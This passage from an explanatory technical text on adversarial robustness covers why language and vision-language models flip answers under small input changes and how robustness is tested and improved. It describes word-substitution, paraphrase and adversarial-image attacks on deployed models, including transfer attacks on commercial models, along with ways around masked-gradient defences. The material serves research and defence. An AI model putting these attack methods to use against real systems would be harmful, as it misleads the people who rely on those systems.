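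The chosen word then becomes part of the input. Explanations in the model's training text usually support the answers they follow, so the model might give a probability of 0.9 to an explanation about cooking after "yes", and 0.9 to an explanation that a tomato is botanically a fruit after "no". A reader sees confident arguments for opposite conclusions, although the probabilities before the first word differed by only four percentage points. Because the model wrote each explanation after the answer, the explanation does not show why the answer changed.

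Real models can come almost as close to a tie. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports a case in which Phi-3-mini, a small language model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, presented in four different orders. The model chose option A every time, so its answers were heat, electrical, solar and light in turn. In the three orders where heat was not option A, it received 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the probability, and option A received the rest. In two of those orders, moving just over 0.06 of the probability from option A to heat would have corrected the answer.

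A longer answer has more places where the text can diverge. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, examined two vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. They took pictures for which a slightly altered copy had changed the final answer, and compared the model's preferred next token on the original and on the copy, after the same preceding text. The two most probable tokens were less than 0.3 apart at 93.0% of the steps where the preferred tokens differed and at 11.7% of the steps where they agreed. Based on their counts, about one in five of the steps with a gap this small produced different tokens.

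In one example, the wording first diverged at "a new task" and "another task", which mean the same thing, but the final answers differed. Jung and colleagues found that confidence on the original picture barely predicted whether an altered copy would change the answer.

### Flips without an attacker

Early work on prompt format measured accuracy rather than individual answers. According to *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that punctuation, spacing and capitalisation could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, and tried 30 options. The gap between the best and worst characters on MMLU was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B.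 GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

The accuracy gap between "@" and "?" means that at least 45.6% of the questions had a right answer with "@" and a wrong or missing one with "?". But the result for "?" is about four standard deviations below GPT-4o's average of 69.3% across all the characters, so it is little evidence of what a typical change of format does. A lower score also does not always mean a contradictory answer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks with five families of prompt format, producing 140,000 outputs, and found that much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether the scoring program could extract an answer.

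Accuracy can also stay the same when individual verdicts change, because gains and losses cancel out. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, using deterministic decoding to exclude sampling randomness. Rewording typically changed accuracy by less than five points, but in the worst case 47% of the sets of equivalent questions received conflicting verdicts. Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, both with the original wording and by majority vote across the rewordings. The two verdicts still differed on 23.1% of the questions.

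For GPT-4.1, the share of sets with conflicting verdicts ranged from 7.7% on a collection of competition mathematics problems to 29.7% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. On the factual benchmarks, the only verdicts were correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a change from one wrong answer to another did not count, and the true number of contradictory answers could be higher.

Changes in individual answers also largely cancel out in the overall results of specialised systems. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reworded questions for four models that interpret pathology images and detected no change in accuracy, although 8% to 23% of the answers changed. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) varied the position of the "unknown" option in a test of social bias. Using one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders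 changed the overall share of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of the questions flipped between "unknown" and a substantive answer.

The order of the options can change a model's answer even when the plausible options stay in place. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) gave models questions with 20 options and found that shuffling all of them changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Shuffling only the options to which the model gave almost no probability still changed 15.3% and 6.0%, respectively. The plausible options kept their letters and positions in that test, so a preference for certain letters or positions cannot explain the result, and the text around those options must have affected the comparison.

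Some models also favour options in a particular position. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomised the order of the options in questions about nuclear policy. In one set of two-option questions, the GPT model chose the option listed second 61.8% of the time, the Claude model 54.7% and the Gemini model 49.9%. A model that ignored order would choose it half the time. If the GPT model answered deterministically, at least 23.6% of its answers (61.8 − 38.2) would change when the options swapped places.

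However, a test for favourite positions can miss flips. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows that when every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness in a model's choice of letters equals the share of questions that flip multiplied by how unevenly the model chooses letters on those questions. If the flips favour no letter, the overall unevenness is zero, however many questions flip. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a case close to this, in which small models changed their results on 25% to 30% of law-school admission questions after a shuffle but showed no consistent preference for a position.

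### Searching for words that flip the answer

An attacker deliberately searches for a wording that changes the model's answer. If each harmless rewording had an independent 2% chance of flipping the answer, an attacker who tried 100 of them would have an 87% chance of finding at least one flip. Trying every combination of synonyms is impractical, because a 20-word sentence with ten possible synonyms for each word has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰.

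Word-substitution attacks therefore usually change one word at a time. The attacker estimates how much each word matters, for example by removing it and measuring how the model's score changes. The attacker then tries synonyms for the most important word, keeps the most damaging one and moves to the next most important word, until the model's answer changes. Attacking the sentence above this way takes at most 220 queries, one for each word and one for each synonym.

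This approach worked well against earlier text classifiers. According to *Breaking BERT* (2025), the 2020 attack BERT-Attack reduced the average accuracy of its target classifiers to below 10%. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) applied similar searches to film reviews, business reviews and news articles, and its targets included Llama 3. The searches took synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, and tried the closest ones first, stopping when the classifier failed or no synonyms remained.

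An attack's high success rate can overstate the classifier's weakness if the word substitutions change the meaning. WordNet groups words by sense, so a program that ignores context may turn "a light comedy" into "a pale comedy". Another method uses a language model to suggest words that fit the gap, but "bad" fits "a ___ film" as well as "good" does. If the replacement reverses the review's opinion, the classifier should change its answer.

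Attackers can also search over the wording of questions. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) changed the question but not the answer options. The search replaced words with synonyms, swapped neighbouring words, deleted words or introduced typos, and favoured changes that lowered the confidence the model stated in its reply. An attacker can use this stated confidence to guide the search even when a service does not reveal its probabilities. Lower confidence may indicate that the answer is close to flipping.

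Paraphrases that make a model fail can look ordinary. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a generator to write such paraphrases for a question-answering model, then compared the successful ones with harmless ones. The successful paraphrases were slightly longer on average and had somewhat more complex syntax, but length alone did not clearly separate the two groups. A filter for strange wording might therefore miss many of them.

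### Images bring back small steps

A vision-language model uses an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into vectors that the language model processes alongside the text vectors. The image vectors do not have to match any token, and they respond when pixels change by a single shade. A white-box attacker can therefore use PGD to raise the probability of "no", as with an image classifier. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels gives the attacker 338,688 values to adjust, in addition to a question that may contain only 20 tokens.

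An attacker may need to target only the image encoder of a vision language model, not the language model itself. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) altered a picture of a military tank so that the encoder's output matched its output for a different subject, and the full model described the tank as an ambulance. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026), which deforms images with artificial wrinkles, gives an example in which a model said that a fighter jet's engines were not running, then said that they were after the image was altered.

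*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested adversarially altered pictures on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, using VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Accuracy fell from 75.5% on unaltered pictures to 28.4% with an ℓ∞ budget of four shades and 26.3% with eight. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* found a smaller drop for Llama 3.2 Vision, 10.4 points at four shades. The drop was nearly the same, 10.2 points, at 255 shades, which would let an attacker replace the whole picture. Either the model answers many of these questions without using the picture, or the attack did not find the most damaging changes.

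Images altered to fool some models can also fool recent commercial models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used 1,000 pairs of pictures and tried to make each model respond to the first picture in a pair as if it were the second. The success rate averaged 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

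The measured success rate depends on how closely the response must match the second picture. With a strict similarity threshold of 0.9, the attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded on only 3.3% to 12.1% of pairs against six slightly older commercial models. A response below this threshold may still be wrong about the original picture.

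Ordinary image processing can also flip a model's answer about a picture. Jung and colleagues tried up to 15 random exposure changes on each picture in a set of physics questions, brightening or darkening it by about half a camera stop. At least one change flipped the answer on 9.6% of questions for GPT-5.5, 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B. The rate for a single random change would be lower. Some of the flips in the two commercial models may be due to sampling randomness, because the researchers used deterministic decoding only where it was available.

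Changing the exposure by half a stop can shift a mid-grey pixel by well over eight shades, which is more than a typical ℓ∞ budget allows, but these changes were not chosen to fool the model. In a separate comparison, exposure changes and other mild alterations that flipped the answer moved the model's internal state about as far as those that did not (an average distance of 15.2 versus 15.6), but in different directions.

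### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models often flip less. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3. The table gives their results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, along with results for two commercial models.

| Model | Accuracy on the original wording | Sets with conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.1% | 31.7% |
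| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.2% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 15.1% |

The four models with about 94% accuracy all have conflict rates between 15% and 17%, so larger models may be more consistent in large part because fewer questions are difficult for them. A very weak model can also be consistent. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-0.6B gave no correct answers to the original questions, and only 8.2% of its sets contained conflicting verdicts, compared with 35.5% for the 32B version. Comparing flip rates without looking at accuracy can therefore make a bad model seem robust.

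The benefit of size also depends on the kind of edit. *FLUKE* (2025) changed the wording of word problems in various ways and scored how much each change disturbed Llama 3.1's results. For misspellings, the score fell from 10% with 8 billion parameters to 2% with 70 billion and stayed there with 405 billion. For edits involving negation, the scores at the same three sizes were 22%, 17% and 18%. In the LSAT study, shuffling changed the results of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on only 0.5% to 6.2% of questions, far fewer than for the small models.

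Other tests found little or no gain from larger models. When Su and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B with the 70B version, the accuracy gap between separator characters widened from 29.1 to 40 points on a test of common-sense questions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for the earlier Llama-2 chat models, where the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7B model to 0.156 for the 70B.

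Deliberate attacks give mixed results as well. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked models that grade the quality of text. Attacks that inserted a sentence succeeded more often as the models grew from 1B to 8B parameters, but the 3B model was generally the most robust. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), altered image-text pairs fooled Qwen2.5-VL about equally often at 3B and 7B. Small models in the GPT-5 series withstood the attacks better than those in the GPT-4.1 series, but the two series may differ in much more than size.

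Longer reasoning could make a model more or less sensitive to small changes in its input. Each extra token is another chance for a near-tie between candidate tokens to change the text, but later steps can also correct an earlier mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this by disrupting models' written reasoning partway through. The models usually recovered, larger ones more reliably, but early disruptions did more damage. Expressions of doubt appeared to help, since performance fell when paraphrasing removed them.

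Faghih and colleagues found that turning on long reasoning in Qwen3 raised accuracy and made answers to paraphrased prompts disagree less, though many flips remained. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) derives an upper limit on how much the output can vary when the input changes, and this limit falls with more reasoning steps. Reducing the limit does not guarantee the same answer, because even a small variation can change the answer when two are nearly tied. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports initial evidence that using more computation when answering improves robustness to deliberate attacks, whereas larger models alone had brought limited gains.

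The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker for altered images. In the tests with the strict similarity threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 3.8% of pairs for the standard version of GPT-5.4 to 3.3% for the reasoning version, but it rose from 12.1% to 15.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.0% to 4.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. This may be because the encoder misrepresents the image before the reasoning begins, so the model has no accurate version to check its conclusions against.

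## How robustness testing finds flips

To measure ordinary accuracy, a tester needs only a set of inputs and their correct labels. A robustness test also needs a rule for which altered copies of those inputs are allowed and a way to search among them. Most random alterations don't flip the model's output, so the result depends on how well the tester searches for the rare ones that do.

### Counting the inputs that survive

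A robustness test of a classifier usually has five steps.

1. State the allowed changes: the norm, the budget and the legal range of each component.
2. State what the attacker knows. Most tests assume a white-box attacker.
3. Measure clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets right.
4. Run several attacks on each input that the classifier got right.
5. Count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it, and divide by the total number of inputs. This gives the robust accuracy.

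Suppose a classifier gets 940 of 1,000 images right. Attack A flips 500 of them and attack B flips 450. A tester who ran only A would report a robust accuracy of 44%, and one who ran only B would report 49%. But 330 images fall to both attacks, 170 only to A and 120 only to B, so 620 fall to at least one. The remaining 320 survive both, which gives a robust accuracy of 32%. Testers should report this figure rather than the average of the two results, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image.

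The 60 images that the classifier got wrong before any attack count as failures. Some papers instead report an attack success rate, which leaves those images out. Here that rate would be 620 out of 940, or 66%, and subtracting it from 100% gives 34% rather than 32%.

A tester can save time, without changing the final count, by giving each attack only the images that earlier attacks failed to flip. The RobustBench tutorial shows this on 50 CIFAR-10 images with an adversarially trained network. The network classifies 46 correctly, and plain PGD leaves 29 correct (58%). A stronger version of PGD flips 19 of the 46, leaving 27 (54%). A second attack flips one more, leaving 26 (52%).

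The same network has a robust accuracy of 59.53% in the full ranking, although the full test uses more attacks. The difference comes from the sample, since the standard error with 50 images is about seven percentage points. It is about 1.5 points with 1,000 images and a robust accuracy of 32%.

### Why the result is an upper bound

Salvatore and colleagues define true robust accuracy as the share of test images that the network gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Testers cannot try every perturbation, so a failed attack shows only that one search found no flip. Finding a flip is conclusive, because anyone can check that the altered copy is within the budget and that the answer is wrong.

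Adding an attack can therefore move an image from the robust group to the flipped group, but it can never move one back. As testers try more attacks, the measured share of robust images can only fall or stay the same, and the true share for those test images is never higher than the measured one.

The gap between measured and true robustness is usually unknown. A certificate, a proof that no flip exists within the budget, gives a lower bound on the true value. For one network in the RobustBench ranking, the proved figure is 32.24% and the measured figure is 32.64%, so the true value is known to within 0.4 points. But that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

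### The four attacks in AutoAttack

If a test's result depends on how hard the tester searches, a defence can look strong because its inventor attacked it badly. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence.

| Attack | How it searches | Problem it is there to catch |
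|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on the usual loss, with an automatic step size | A badly chosen step size |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search with a different loss, aimed at nine other classes in turn | Extreme scores that make the usual gradient vanish |
| Targeted FAB | A search for the nearest flip, also aimed at nine classes | Flips that a search for the highest loss overlooks |
| Square | Random changes to square patches, with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients | Gradients that are missing or misleading |

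Automatic PGD starts with large steps to explore the allowed region, then shrinks them to refine the best result. Its first step is twice the budget. With a budget of eight shades, that is 16 shades, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. The attack checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run are after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and that check left the step size unchanged. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far.

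The second attack addresses the weakness in the usual loss that made defensive distillation look effective. Suppose the scores for three classes are 5, 4 and 1, and the first class is right. Its probability is 72%, and PGD can follow the gradient. Multiplying all the network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers or make any input harder to flip. But the right class's probability is now so close to 100% that the gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

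Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides one difference between scores by another:

DLR = −(score of the right class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

In the example, this is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25, with or without the factor of 1,000. The value becomes positive only when the classifier gives a wrong answer. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, whose gradient was zero in almost every component. PGD had little effect until they divided the scores by a constant.

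In a comparison of attacks on 43 networks, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Plain PGD at its best setting gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the usual loss and 50.47% with the DLR loss. The automatic step size lowered these figures to 54.00% and 48.53%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. The robust accuracy they measured was lower than the published figure for all but two of the networks, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence but did not claim that it would find every flip.

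### Masked gradients and adaptive attacks

A defence masks its gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the nearby flips. Suppose a defender rounds each component of the toy classifier's input to the nearest 0.1. At (0.60, 0.50), moving a component by 0.01 no longer changes the scores, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. But the perturbation (−0.06, 0.06) still causes a flip. It moves the input to (0.54, 0.56), which rounds to (0.5, 0.6), where A scores 2.1 and B scores 2.3.

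In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partly. One of their methods was the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the defended network normally to get its answer but replaces the step that masks the gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. In the toy example, the attacker would treat the rounding as if it left the input unchanged, which restores the gradient (2, −2).

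BPDA is one form of adaptive attack, an attack designed around a particular defence. By 2020 many researchers knew to test their defences this way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all 13 recent defences they examined, although most of the papers had included an adaptive test. A researcher who wants a defence to work may stop testing after a few failed attacks, while an attacker has every reason to keep trying.

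CIFAR-10 tests by Mądry and colleagues showed that too few steps can also make a network look more robust than it is. A network from their paper now stands at 44.04% in the ranking after AutoAttack, slightly below their 20-step PGD result. But many steps do not guarantee a strong attack. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss stopped rising after a few steps, so further steps added almost nothing.

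Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a faulty test. One is that a single-step attack beats a multi-step one. Another is that a black-box attack finds flips that a white-box attack misses. A third is that robust accuracy stays above zero even when the budget is large enough to replace the whole image. The test of Llama 3.2 Vision described earlier shows this third sign, although a faulty attack is not the only possible explanation.

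### Re-evaluations since 2020

Adaptive attacks are still lowering published results. RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has established. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 ranking included three networks made by adding a new component to an existing robust network. One component is based on a differential equation (a neural ODE). The other, MeanSparse, suppresses small variations in the network's internal features.

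| Added component | AutoAttack alone | After further attacks | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse, on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |

Under AutoAttack alone, all three components appear to improve robustness by one to five points. Further attacks turn each gain into a loss. For the neural ODE, the testers made adversarial examples on the original network and transferred them to the modified one. For MeanSparse, they used BPDA with both versions of automatic PGD. These results remove the original evidence of improvement, but they do not prove that the components do harm, because all the figures are upper bounds and testers may have searched harder on the modified networks.

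The higher figures are still in use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary networks published in July, still gives 75.28% for the first MeanSparse network. It also gives 62.12% for a MeanSparse network on ImageNet, where the best-known figure is 58.92%.

*Auto-ART* (2026) describes software that automates some of the checks for a faulty test. Its experiments use ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with listed robust accuracies between 43.21% and 70.69%. Before the main attacks, the software checks each network for signs of masked gradients, including a large gap between white-box and black-box results. It then attacks with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets, where ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes. Using several norms helps because a network can withstand a slight change to every pixel and still fail when a few pixels change a lot.

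In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026), Durgule asked whether the path of an attack reveals more than its final result. He trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on the networks. He trained two of them adversarially, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
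|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The second row shows that robust accuracy can't be interpreted without its perturbation budget, because the same network looks fairly robust at 0.1 and almost defenceless at 0.2.

Durgule concludes that the loss during an attack is a poor guide to robustness, because the two adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses (0.388 and 0.440) even though their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differ by 60 points. But he recorded those losses at a budget of 0.1, where the robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar losses are to be expected. He also reports that the number of steps before the first wrong answer separates the networks more clearly. At a budget of 0.1, however, about 85% and 89% of the correctly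 classified images survive the full test, so there is little difference between the networks to detect.

His result on gradients is more convincing. At the first step, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 in the one trained at 0.2. The two networks were almost equally robust at the budget of this test, so steady gradients did not indicate robustness there. The study covers one small network design and uses only PGD, and a stronger set of attacks might lower all the robust accuracies.

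### The best current figures

RobustBench restricts the defences it accepts because no fixed set of attacks works against every defence. According to its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* entry, a defended network must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time and contain no optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder. The rules make the comparison more reliable, but they also make the ranking of little use for judging defences that add random noise or repeatedly clean up the input.

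The table gives the highest robust accuracies under ℓ∞ attack, with ordinary networks for comparison. The CIFAR-10 figures are from April 2026 and the ImageNet figures from about March 2025. Bunzel notes that the newest network in RobustBench dates from 2024.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
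| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.00% |

An attacker can flip practically every correct answer from the ordinary networks, but only about a fifth from the most robust CIFAR-10 network and a quarter from the most robust ImageNet network. The two robust accuracies are not directly comparable because the limit on perturbation size is half as large for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network also needed 300 million synthetic images for training.

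Some results are not in the ranking. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), for example, reports 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. That figure would be well above the best in the table if the budget were the same.

The ordinary networks in the table are a poor baseline for clean accuracy because the robust ones are much larger. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the networks robust to ℓ∞ attacks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate for CIFAR-10 and 8.5 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is approximate because more than half of those comparisons used a similar design instead of the same one.

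### Testing with common corruptions

Other tests check for flips that happen without an attacker. A corruption test applies effects such as fog, blur, noise or compression to the test images and measures the network's accuracy on the altered images. These effects aren't tailored to a particular network. They come in several levels of severity and can change pixels by much more than eight shades.

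A network that resists attacks can do badly on such a test. RobustBench's documentation compares four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with the heaviest level of fog. The ordinary network gets 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained networks get 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog changes the broad, smooth patterns in an image, and adversarially trained networks probably depend more on these patterns. According to the documentation, adversarial training still helps on average across all the CIFAR-10 corruptions.

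On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-50, with a robust accuracy of 0%, classifies 39.48% of corrupted images correctly. An adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 has a robust accuracy of 38.14% but classifies 36.09% of corrupted images correctly. Robustness to attacks and robustness to corruption are therefore poor predictors of each other. The best network on the corruption test, a vision transformer called DeiT Base, reaches 67.55%.

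Corruption tests cannot reveal a worst case because they apply a fixed list of effects instead of searching for one. Developers can also tune a network to those effects. Partly for this reason, RobustBench added a second set of ImageNet corruptions in 2022. Its 12 effects include camera flash, low light, video compression and blur that depends on how far away objects are.

The usual score can also hide flips, because answers that become correct offset answers that become wrong, as they do in accuracy on reworded questions. To count flips, a tester has to compare the model's answer on each corrupted image with its answer on the original.

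### Invariance tests for text

An invariance test makes this pairwise comparison. The tester edits a text in a way that should not affect the answer, such as correcting a typo, changing a person's name or rewording a question, and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. The study by Faghih and colleagues, described in the previous section, is a large invariance test.

The tester does not need to know the right answer, so the test works on questions that nobody has labelled. But someone has to check that the edit preserves the meaning. Changing a name doesn't matter in most arithmetic problems, but it does in a question about that person. Free-text answers also need a rule for what counts as a change, because two replies can be worded differently and mean the same thing.

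Each extra edit is another chance to find a flip, so flip rates from two tests are comparable only if the tests use similar edits and the same number of them. Even a long list of edits is a small sample of the possible wordings, so an attacker who searches may find a flip that the test missed.

If the right answers are available, the tester can combine accuracy and consistency by counting a question as passed only when the model answers every version correctly. This corresponds to robust accuracy, with a fixed list of edits in place of a search. In Faghih and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of the original GSM8K questions correctly, and 15.1% of its question sets contained conflicting verdicts. If each set includes the original wording, then for between 78.9% and 84.9% of the questions, the model answered every version correctly.

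An invariance test that doesn't use correct answers cannot detect a mistake the model makes on every version of an input. A model that answered "yes" to everything would pass. Testers can catch this by adding edits that should change the answer, such as inserting "not" into a sentence, and counting a failure when the answer stays the same.

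## How flips are reduced and ruled out

Developers can use attacks to improve a model as well as to test it. In adversarial training, they attack the model throughout training and teach it the right answers on the altered inputs. This makes flips rarer but does not rule them out. Ruling them out requires a certificate, which developers get mainly through randomized smoothing or formal verification.

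### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training data small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each input with the largest loss an attacker could cause there, which gives the min-max problem

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights, E for the average over the data, and δ for any perturbation within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. Training alternates between them.

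1. Take a small batch of training inputs with their labels.
2. Run PGD against the current weights to find a damaging perturbation of each input.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered inputs and the original labels.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Start again with a new batch and a new search, because the weights have changed.

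In one round with the toy classifier, the input is (0.60, 0.50), the correct class is A, and the budget is 0.06. The inner search finds (0.54, 0.56), where the classifier outputs B. A weight update with a step size of 0.1 then changes A's score from 3x₁ + x₂ to 3.028x₁ + 1.029x₂, and B's from x₁ + 3x₂ to 0.972x₁ + 2.971x₂. This raises the margin at the original input from 0.20 to 0.26. An attacker can still reduce the margin by at most 0.24, so no allowed perturbation of this input now flips the output. But the margin at (0.50, 0.60), which belongs to class B, falls from 0.20 to 0.14. Training has to balance such gains and losses over all the data.

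Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

Adversarial training can fail if its inner search for adversarial examples is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the fast gradient sign method and allowed large perturbations, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of examples this method produces and were not robust to PGD. The network also has to be large enough. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave the same answer to every input when trained against PGD.

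Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided the errors under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs the model gets wrong before any attack, and the boundary error is the share it gets right but an attacker can flip. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, these were 6% and 62%. Their training method, TRADES, lets the developer choose how much weight to give each.

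### What it costs

Each step of the inner search needs its own gradient, so Johnson and Rim estimate that training with K steps takes roughly K times as much computation as ordinary training. Developers can reduce the computation by reusing perturbations between batches, taking a single step from a random starting point with extra safeguards, or replacing the search with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes around each input.

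Johnson and Rim's method is a penalty that needs no gradients with respect to the input. It finds sensitive directions from the pattern of active and inactive units in the network. On MNIST, it took 8.7 times less computation than 40-step training and gave the same robustness for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 length. 40-step training gave more robustness against larger perturbations. They did not test the method on larger images.

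Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 95.2% accurate with ordinary training and 87.3% accurate with adversarial training. In Bunzel's comparison, the average loss depended on the task and the budget. It was 3.5 percentage points for CIFAR-10 networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 17.5 points for networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 loss was 14.0 points when only networks with exactly the same design were compared. Only two robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points.

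Newer training methods can raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy while barely changing the average of the two. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods on a small network for CIFAR-10. AWP, from 2020, reached 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy, while SOVR, from 2023, reached 81.90% and 49.40%. Their averages differ by only 0.05 percentage points.

### Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

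*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1. The first component of the input equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other 3,072 components are weak signals like those in the earlier example, here each shifted by 0.054 towards y, with noise of standard deviation 1. Their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.108 can reverse the shift.

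After this attack, a typical input with y = +1 has a first component of +1 and faint components that point to −1. An unaltered input with y = −1 looks the same in the 5% of cases where its first component is wrong, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong for one of the two. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies at most a fifth of these unusual unaltered inputs, so it classifies at most a fifth of the attacked typical inputs correctly. This limits its robust accuracy to 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the first component has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

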